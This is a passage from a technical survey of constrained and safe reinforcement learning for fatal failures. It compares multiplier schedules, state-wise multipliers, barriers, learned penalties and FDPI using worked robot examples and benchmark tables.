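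The agent also observes how much of its budget remains. This matters when two routes to a goal cross inside a hazardous area, because the agent can finish by either route from there only if it knows how much cost it has already incurred.

Sootla and colleagues developed two methods for adjusting the budget. PI Simmer follows a preset schedule using a proportional-integral controller. The controller raises the budget when the measured cost is below the scheduled value and lowers it when the cost is above. It also limits the size of each change and uses an adjustable reset to keep its running sum from building up. Q Simmer needs no schedule. After each round of training, it raises, lowers or keeps the budget, and it learns from a reward for sensible choices. For example, after a clear violation it receives 2 points for lowering the budget and loses 1 for raising it.

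PI Simmer and Q Simmer each had to swing a pendulum upright while avoiding a range of unsafe angles, with the constraint applying to every episode. After an initial burst of violations, both kept violations low and had fewer unsafe episodes than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but it had the advantage of a prepared schedule.

On Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues used a PID multiplier and raised the limit on average cost from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The method achieved about the same reward as PID alone and generally incurred less cost during training, but it needed more data because it has to learn a series of policies for different cost limits. They found no way to eliminate the initial burst of violations without further assumptions about the environment.

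Their results do not carry over easily to fatal failures. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, a single crash exceeds any budget below 1, so requiring every episode to stay within a budget of 0.5 is the same as requiring it to stay within a budget of 0. The remaining budget also tells the agent nothing useful, because it stays the same until the crash. Neither problem arises with the pendulum, whose cost depends on how far it enters the unsafe range.

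A limit on average failure probability can change gradually, but starting with a strict limit has little effect on windup because nearly all of it comes from the early failures. Over the 20 unsafe updates, a limit of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would add only 0.018 to a sum of about 5.

Starting with a loose limit helps much more. If the limit is 0.1 during the unsafe updates, the sum reaches about 3 instead of 5. Ten perfectly safe updates then bring it down to 2, which would take 3,000 under a fixed limit of 0.001. The moving target in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' ADRC controller uses the same principle.

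Starting with a loose limit causes more failures in training. Once λ has come down, the policy can settle at a failure probability of 0.1 until the limit tightens. Over 30 updates of 100 episodes each, that is about 300 crashes, compared with about 3 at the final limit. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. A loose start also doesn't remove the need to reach a large λ*. When the ledge robot's limit tightens from 0.1 to 0.001, λ* rises from 5.7 to 297, so with η = 1 the violations after the change still have to add up to about 291.

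### Tightening the limit on purpose

Designers sometimes train with a limit that is permanently stricter than the one they need. A primal-dual method that learns from a finite sample usually returns a policy slightly over its limit. If the training limit is d − κ instead of d, where κ is a small safety margin, the policy can exceed it by up to κ and still stay within d.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use this idea in an algorithm called CSPDA. They assume that some policy satisfies every constraint by at least ϕ, and choose κ smaller than ϕ so that the tightened problem remains feasible. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that CSPDA can come within ε of the best return with no constraint violation. (Here ε is the permitted shortfall in return, not the strength of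 a leak.) The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε⁵ for an earlier zero-violation method.

Zero violation means that the expected cost stays within the limit, so a policy with d = 0.001 may still fail once in 1,000 episodes. The guarantee requires a simulator that can start from any state and action, which few real systems provide.

The number of samples in the guarantee also grows as 1/ϕ². A survival constraint leaves very little room to tighten the limit, because even a policy that never fails is only d below it, and at d = 0 there is no room at all. Lowering d from 0.1 to 0.001 can reduce ϕ by a factor of 100 and so raise the number of samples in the guarantee by a factor of 10,000. Bai and colleagues also list a lower bound for zero-violation methods that grows as 1/ϕ², so this growth is not specific to CSPDA.

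Tightening the limit from d to d − κ makes multiplier growth worse because it shrinks the denominator in the Slater bound on λ*. In the earlier example of a policy that stands still, with d = 0.001 and κ = 0.0009, the bound rises from 100,000 to a million. The actual multiplier λ* also rises, from 297 to about 2,530 if the ledge robot aims for 0.0001 instead of 0.001. A perfectly safe policy then lowers λ by only 0.0001η per update, so any excess in λ takes ten times as long to remove.

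A designer can also combine a leak with a tighter limit so that their effects on the final policy cancel. At the ledge, with ε = 0.000001 and a true limit of 0.001, the leak adds 0.000297 to the failure probability at the right multiplier, λ*. Tightening the limit to 0.000703 brings the failure probability back to 0.001. If windup leaves λ ten times too large, λ initially falls about 3.7 times as fast as it would without the leak. The designer needs a good estimate of λ* to set the tighter limit, and a smaller d leaves less room for the correction.

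### Whether to relax a fatal constraint

The argument against relaxation is that no amount of reward should justify some failures. *Saute RL* gives the example of aircraft, which should ideally take off and land safely with probability one. Bai and colleagues mention power systems and autonomous vehicles, where a violation could be catastrophic. Whenever a cap restricts λ, it also lets the agent trade failures for reward, which Geibel and Wysotzki objected to. An agent running their chemical plant would accept more explosions if each one came with at least Λ units of extra yield.

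Supporters of relaxation can reply that a limit that no policy can meet does not make anyone safer. Keeping it only makes λ grow until the agent ignores the task, as in Ding and colleagues' monitoring experiment. On this view, a designer who relaxes the limit acknowledges a risk that was always there and has to decide how much of it to accept.

The reply is convincing for infeasible limits, but caps and leaks also relax feasible ones, because neither distinguishes a limit that no policy can meet from one that a policy can meet by giving up reward. The ledge robot can meet a limit of 0.000001 by widening its margin from 3.09 to 4.75, which lowers its reward by 1.66 units. With a cap of 297, it instead takes 1,000 times the permitted risk to keep that reward.

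A designer can check whether the limit is feasible by first training a policy only to minimize failure. If that policy meets the limit, the limit is feasible, and infeasibility is not a reason to relax it. If the policy fails too often, the limit may be infeasible, though training may also have missed a safer policy. The designer can then raise d to just above the lowest failure probability found. This still relaxes the constraint, but it makes the accepted risk an explicit probability that others can examine.

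Capping the multiplier is less transparent, because the resulting risk depends on the task. A cap of 297 leads to a failure probability of 0.001 when the gust at the ledge follows a bell curve. The same cap gives about 0.0000028 when the density of the gust falls linearly to zero at 1, and zero when the gust is uniform. The designer learns the accepted risk only by measuring the trained policy. Confirming a failure probability below 0.000001 with 95% confidence takes about 3 million episodes without a failure.

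The experiments do not settle the dispute, because none of the tests of permanent relaxation involved a fatal failure. Calian and colleagues say their method is not meant for catastrophic violations, and the constraints on Ding and colleagues' robots were visiting targets. Their results support relaxing limits on service, time or resources. Applying them to survival requires a separate judgement about how bad a failure would be.

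Temporary relaxation is easier to defend, because the final policy still has to meet the original limit. The objection is that it allows failures during training, but these do no harm in simulation. However, a temporary relaxation becomes permanent if training ends too soon, and this can happen even without a cap or schedule. Suppose the ledge robot has a limit of 0.000001, starts with λ = 0, and always uses the best margin for the current multiplier. With η = 1, λ reaches only about 250 after 100,000 updates. The robot then fails with probability 0.0012, slightly more often than it would with a cap of 297.

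## State-by-state multipliers, barriers and learned penalties

Caps, leaks and schedules restrain the multiplier λ, but they still give risk the same weight in every state. A robot in an open field gives up as much reward to avoid a unit of risk as a robot beside a cliff, and crashes at the cliff raise λ in the field too. Some methods let the multiplier vary from state to state. Others rule out dangerous actions altogether or derive a fixed failure penalty from the task itself.

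### A multiplier for every state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, replace the limit on average cost with a separate limit for each starting state from which some policy can meet it. Let v(s) be the expected return from state s, and v_C(s) the expected discounted cost. Their algorithm, FAC, trains a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s), and the policy maximizes the average over states of

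v(s) − λ(s)(v_C(s) − d)

Training raises λ(s) where v_C(s) is above d and lowers it where v_C(s) is below d. Far from any hazard, the multiplier can stay at zero, so the policy learns from the reward alone there.

In theory, the size of the multiplier also classifies the state. It is zero where the agent is safe with room to spare, and positive but finite where the constraint only just holds. Where no policy can bring the cost down to d, every update raises λ(s), so it grows without limit. A single multiplier would apply that growth to every state, as in the example of the car that sometimes starts too close to a pedestrian. FAC confines the growth to the infeasible states and uses it to identify them. In practice, Ma and colleagues treat any multiplier above 2 as infinite, a threshold they chose based on the scales of return and cost.

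The table compares FAC with two methods that use one multiplier, on two Safety Gym tasks that allow at most 10% of an episode's steps to be dangerous. The last two rows show how many of 100 test episodes broke that limit. (TRPO is a predecessor of PPO.)

| | FAC | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, button task | 17.1 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Return, car task | 7.5 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
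| Episodes over the limit, button task | 3 | 52 | 66 |
| Episodes over the limit, car task | 8 | 69 | 47 |

About half of the single-multiplier methods' episodes broke the limit, as expected for methods that only had to satisfy it on average. The comparison mostly shows the effect of a stricter constraint. FAC also had the highest return on three speed-limited robots, but this may be because it uses SAC as its base algorithm and the other methods do not.

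Ma and colleagues also prove, under convexity assumptions, that the best policy under state-by-state limits earns at least as much as the best policy under an average limit. Another of their theorems shows that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state-by-state limits also meets the average one, so it cannot earn more than the best policy under the average limit. When both theorems apply, the best returns must be equal.

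Separate multipliers do not prevent windup either. At d = 0, no state's own data lowers its multiplier. Ma and colleagues delay training the multiplier network until the predicted cost is close to the limit, which resembles integral separation. They acknowledge that FAC still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated.

### How errors spread between neighbouring states

A neural network cannot change its output for one state alone. Suppose raising λ by 1 at a hazard also raises it by 0.6 at a safe spot nearby. If the violation at the hazard is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, then after 100 updates λ is 5 at the hazard and 3 at the safe spot. With d = 0, the safe spot's violation is zero, so it adds nothing to the update that would lower its multiplier.

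Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this spread makes multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers do. (They are not the group behind the ADRC multiplier.) Forgetting makes the problem worse. Once the policy avoids a hazardous area, new training data rarely includes that area, so later updates can erase the multiplier learned for it even though the hazard is still there.

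Their method, ALaM, applies the squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian in each state. Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from s. The weight on the cost in the policy update is then

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty. Whenever the typical violation exceeds 1/ρ, the algorithm raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5. The same expression also serves as a training target for the multiplier network, which learns to match it by ordinary regression.

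ALaM's regression counteracts the spread. At the safe spot F is zero, so the target equals the old multiplier. If a training step raises the multiplier there along with the one at the hazard, the next steps pull it back towards that target. FAC's gradient rule has no such correction. The benefit depends on taking several steps towards the same target, because on the first step both rules move the network in the same direction wherever the target is positive. ALaM takes five small steps per update, so it probably removes only part of the spread.

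Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds for each. All the Lagrangian methods used SAC as their base, so the comparison is fairer than the one in the FAC paper. FAC and single-multiplier SAC both oscillated strongly. PID control reduced the oscillation but often lost return. In the harder button tasks, single-multiplier SAC severely violated the constraints, while FAC and PID were too cautious. ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. Replacing its regression with gradient ascent made it oscillate more.

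Their maps of λ(s) show the spread. In a task with goals and obstacles, FAC's network gave almost every position a high multiplier when the robot was moving fast. As speed increased, ALaM's multipliers rose around the obstacles, because braking distances lengthened, and fell inside them, because a faster robot leaves sooner. A multiplier that is high everywhere is effectively a single large multiplier, so FAC can lose its main advantage in the states where the agent needs to distinguish danger from safety.

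ALaM does not solve the problem of a zero limit, because at that limit its training target is never lower than the current multiplier. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.1 in their experiments to avoid over-cautious policies. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state from which a single unsafe step is certain 230 steps later has a discounted cost slightly below 0.1, so it still counts as safe. Their convergence proof assumes exact networks, a concave return, a convex cost and a finite optimal multiplier. No such multiplier exists for the robot at the ledge when d = 0.

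### Switching between reward and safety

RESPO, whose multiplier cap appeared earlier as an estimate of how large λ must be, treats doomed states differently. Ganai and colleagues train a network to predict φ(s), the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state from s. φ is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise equals the average of φ over the possible next states, so the agent can learn it step by step without using the reward.

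The version of φ that matters belongs to the safest possible policy. In a deterministic environment it is 0 inside the viability kernel and 1 outside. The objective in each state is

(1 − φ(s)) v(s) − φ(s) v_C(s)

with the constraint that v_C(s) is zero for every starting state from which the agent can stay safe. Inside the kernel the agent therefore maximizes reward while staying safe. Outside it the reward drops out, and the agent minimizes its total future cost.

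In a random environment, φ can take any value between 0 and 1. If a multiplier λ enforces the constraint in proportion to 1 − φ(s), the cost has λ + φ/(1 − φ) times the weight of the reward. The term φ/(1 − φ) is 1 when φ is 0.5 and 99 when φ is 0.99. The survival term can thus dominate in nearly hopeless states without a large λ, and those states do not increase the penalty for risk in other states.

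An earlier method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), minimizes the worst future violation in doomed states instead of the total. Suppose a car hits a wall hard once and then scrapes it lightly 20 times. Avoiding the scrapes would lower the total cost but leave the worst violation unchanged, so RCRL's objective doesn't reward it. Ganai and colleagues prove that in deterministic problems with a discount factor close enough to 1, their optimal policy returns to safety whenever some policy can. They report high rewards with few or no violations across several sets of simulated robots. This advantage disappears if failure ends the episode, because the policy then has no chance to return to safety.

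RESPO still has a multiplier for the states that can be made safe. With a constraint of zero cost, this multiplier can only rise, until it reaches the cap. The estimate of φ can also be too high. An untrained policy fails from almost every state, so an estimate based on its experience can be close to 1 in states that a skilled policy would survive. At φ = 0.99 the reward keeps only 1% of its weight, and the agent may stop pursuing the task in those states even if λ is zero.

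### Barriers learned apart from the reward

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, do without a price. For each state s and action a, their algorithm stores a barrier value B(s, a), which is either 0 or −∞. All entries start at 0. After a step from s to s′, the update is

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − damage) + the highest B(s′, a′) over the next actions a′

where damage is 1 if the step violated the constraint and 0 otherwise. Since log 0 is −∞, one violation rules out the action for good. The algorithm also rules out an action if it has led to a state where every further action is already ruled out. Bans therefore spread backwards from each failure.

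An ordinary method such as Q-learning then learns the reward and chooses among the remaining actions. Castellano and colleagues justify this split by giving every policy that might violate the constraint a value of −∞. Adding the barrier to that value changes nothing, so the agent can learn the barrier separately without changing the problem.

Among the allowed actions, the survival term is zero and the reward has its full influence. There is no step size to tune or accumulated sum to unwind, and failures on one ledge do not make the agent more cautious on open ground. Survival has strict priority, as it would with an infinite multiplier, but the reward still decides between equally safe actions.

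The method is useful only if the agent can avoid damage with certainty. On Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, where every non-goal square carries some risk, a correct barrier would be −∞ everywhere and leave the agent with no action to take. The same would happen to the robot at the ledge if the gusts followed a bell curve. The agent also has to experience damage to learn, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of immediate failure looks safe for a million attempts on average. Because bans are permanent, one faulty sensor reading can rule out a safe action.

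### Tracking the remaining budget

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, a follow-up from the same group, extends barriers to problems that allow a fixed number of units of damage per episode. The agent's state now includes how many units it has left. For each action, the algorithm calculates the smallest budget with which the agent can take it and still be certain of staying within the limit:

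b(s, a) = the largest value, over all possible next states s′, of [damage on this step + the smallest b(s′, a′)]

The calculation starts with b = 0 everywhere and repeats until the values settle. The agent may then take any action whose b is no larger than its remaining budget.

Only the set of possible transitions matters here, not their exact probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least q, it is enough to try each action in each state

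(1/q) × ln(2S²A/δ)

times, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance of missing a transition. For 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,430 tries when q is 0.01 and about 14.3 million when q is one in a million. The paper calls this sample-efficient because the number does not grow with the length of the task or the required accuracy. But it grows in inverse proportion to the rarest transition, just as the multiplier did for a rare fatal gamble. The difficulty of rare events has moved from the size of a weight to the amount of data.

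*Saute RL* also adds the remaining budget to the state, but for deep reinforcement learning with continuous costs. The agent receives its normal reward while some budget remains and a large penalty once it has run out. The method has no multiplier that could wind up. When failure is fatal, the remaining budget adds no useful information to the state, so the method amounts to a fixed penalty, which has to exceed the threshold p* to make the agent safe.

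### Learning the failure penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) try to find a sufficient penalty automatically. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, whatever the task reward. It has to be large if tasks take a long time, because the agent then has more reward to weigh against a failure, or if the agent's actions barely change the probability of failure.

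Calculating the penalty exactly would require a model of the environment, so the algorithm estimates it during training from the gap between the highest and lowest predicted values. When the agent fails, it receives this penalty in place of the reward. One of their tests was a Safety Gym navigation task modified so that any collision ends the episode, which is much closer to a survival constraint than the usual accumulated cost. They report that agents learned safe policies in continuous-control tasks like this one.

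A calculated penalty does not depend on how often earlier policies failed, but it can still be too large early in training. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the task's values can differ by up to 100. In the earlier walking example, a penalty of 100 gives the first attempts a score of −25, so standing in place would still score higher.

### Do safer policies learn less about danger?

Most of these methods rely on a learned estimate of where failure is avoidable. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that this estimate gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. The worse estimate then leads the policy to make dangerous mistakes. They call this the safety paradox. Sparse rewards do not cause the same problem, because an agent finds more of them as it improves.

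Their analysis uses the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This is the discounted cost of a one-off failure. Suppose the agent estimates it by averaging over K sampled runs from one state, and N has mean n and standard deviation σ. They prove that the average relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^n

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so n rises and the second term grows. Another theorem shows that σ rises too if the agent's distance from danger changes by a bounded amount per step and the time it takes to cover the first part of that distance is only weakly correlated with the time it takes to cover the rest.

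A random walk shows the size of the effect. Danger lies 10 steps to the right, and at each step the agent moves right with probability 0.9 or, under a safer policy, 0.6. Otherwise it moves left. With γ = 0.97 and 100 sampled runs, the figures are:

| | Moves right 90% of the time | Moves right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to violation | 12.5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 35 |
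| Upper bound on average relative error | 2% | 520% |
| Approximate actual error | 0.6% | 5% |

Yang and colleagues use the same kind of walk as an illustration, but they overstate the variance by a factor equal to the distance, here 10, because they multiply the time for one stage by 10 instead of adding the times of 10 independent stages. Their conclusion still holds, since the actual error rises about eightfold. The bound greatly exaggerates this increase, partly because its second term, unlike the true error, does not shrink with more samples.

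The theorems also don't cover the policies that matter most for a survival constraint. They apply only when a violation is certain to happen eventually and the agent moves closer to danger at least half the time. A policy that fails in one episode out of 1,000 and stays safe forever in the rest meets neither condition.

If an agent estimates its failure probability ρ from 10,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.001 when ρ is 0.01 (10% of ρ) and about 0.0001 when ρ is 0.0001 (100% of ρ). Because the absolute error shrinks, scarce violations do little harm if the agent only has to check whether its risk is below 0.1. They matter when the limit is about as small as ρ, or when a large multiplier magnifies the error. Neural networks can also forget, which this calculation doesn't account for. A table of barriers largely avoids that problem because a stored ban remains in place when the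 agent stops failing.

### A second policy that fails on purpose

Yang and colleagues use feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), which trains a second policy to violate the constraint and so supply the missing violations. FDPI switches this policy on when the main policy classifies more than 95% of recent states as safe. The second policy then collects half of the data, and the total stays the same. FDPI requires the second policy to stay similar to the main one and reweights its data by how likely the main policy would have been to take the same actions.

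The main policy uses a network that predicts the discounted risk of each action, instead of a survival multiplier. The update increases the expected return when the predicted risk is at most ε = 0.1 and reduces the risk otherwise. A threshold of zero would not work because small prediction errors would make nearly every action look unsafe.

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero. The table gives average returns for four of them, with the average number of unsafe steps per episode in brackets. The fixed-penalty agent used a penalty coefficient of 1 and a different base algorithm, DSAC-T.

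| Task | SAC with one multiplier | Fixed penalty | FDPI without the second policy | FDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 14.7 (0.09) | 24.7 (0.58) | 26.5 (0.61) | 25.8 (0.09) |
| PointPush | 14.5 (2.27) | 21.1 (0.38) | 19.1 (0.78) | 22.7 (0.44) |
| Walker2d | 2,681 (0.00) | 2,752 (0.01) | 2,787 (0.01) | 2,620 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 1,585 (84) | 3,122 (6.7) | 2,948 (2.2) | 3,119 (0.33) |

On PointGoal, the single multiplier and FDPI had the same cost, but the multiplier's return was 11 points lower. This shows clear over-conservatism under a limit of zero, but without the values of λ it does not prove that multiplier growth was the cause. On Walker2d, the single multiplier's return was no lower than FDPI's. The fixed penalty also did well, so a suitable constant weight and a strong base algorithm can achieve much of what the more elaborate method does.

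The second policy raised the share of unsafe samples roughly tenfold on most tasks, from a level usually below 1%. Errors in the risk estimate clustered much more closely around zero in the four tasks where Yang and colleagues measured them. Late spikes in cost also disappeared. These results support the claim that scarce violations harm the estimate in practice, whatever the weaknesses of the theorems. The effect on final safety was clear on PointGoal, but on PointPush the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

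The reweighting is fragile because it multiplies one probability ratio per step, and the permitted difference between the policies is large enough to shrink the typical weight by a factor of e⁵ at each step. After ten steps at that limit, a sample would have almost no weight, so the method works only if the policies stay much closer than the limit requires. Doubling the permitted difference raised the average normalized cost across eight tasks from 0.003 to 0.060. FDPI is also restricted to simulators, because a policy that crashes deliberately cannot train on a real road.

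Shengbo Eben Li of Tsinghua University co-authored the papers on FAC, ALaM and FDPI and the work on integral separation, so independent tests would help. Two of these papers also give different impressions of the same baseline, FDPI without its second policy. It nearly tied for the highest average return in Yang and colleagues' tests, but Zhang and colleagues found it too cautious on the button tasks.

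### Where the difficulty goes

FAC and ALaM confine the dominance of survival terms to part of the environment but don't remove it. RESPO prevents states where a violation is already unavoidable from raising the multiplier, but it keeps a multiplier for the other states. Barriers remove dominance in problems that are small enough for a tabular method and predictable enough to guarantee safety. Fixed and learned penalties avoid windup, though they can still outweigh the reward while the agent is unskilled.

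FDPI's switching rule removes the growing weight and depends instead on an accurate risk estimate. At the ledge, the robot narrows its margin when the predicted risk is below ε and widens it when the risk is above, so it settles where the prediction equals ε. With ε = 0.1, it would keep a margin of 1.28 and fall one time in ten. A failure limit of 0.001 would require ε = 0.001 and predictions accurate to a fraction of that. Discounting loosens the threshold further. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Yang and colleagues use for costs, an action that leads to certain failure 76 steps later still counts as safe at ε = 0.1.

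In return, mistakes are easier to undo. Once the risk estimate for an action falls below the threshold, the reward regains its full influence on the next update, whereas an oversized multiplier at d = 0.001 may need thousands of safe updates to come down. But the agent must keep collecting the data that would correct the estimate. If a robot falls in 30% of its first attempts at walking, the switching rule classes those attempts as unsafe and trains the robot to avoid them, however much reward a skilled walk would earn. FDPI's second policy would keep producing falls, but not the careful steps the robot needs to learn to walk safely.
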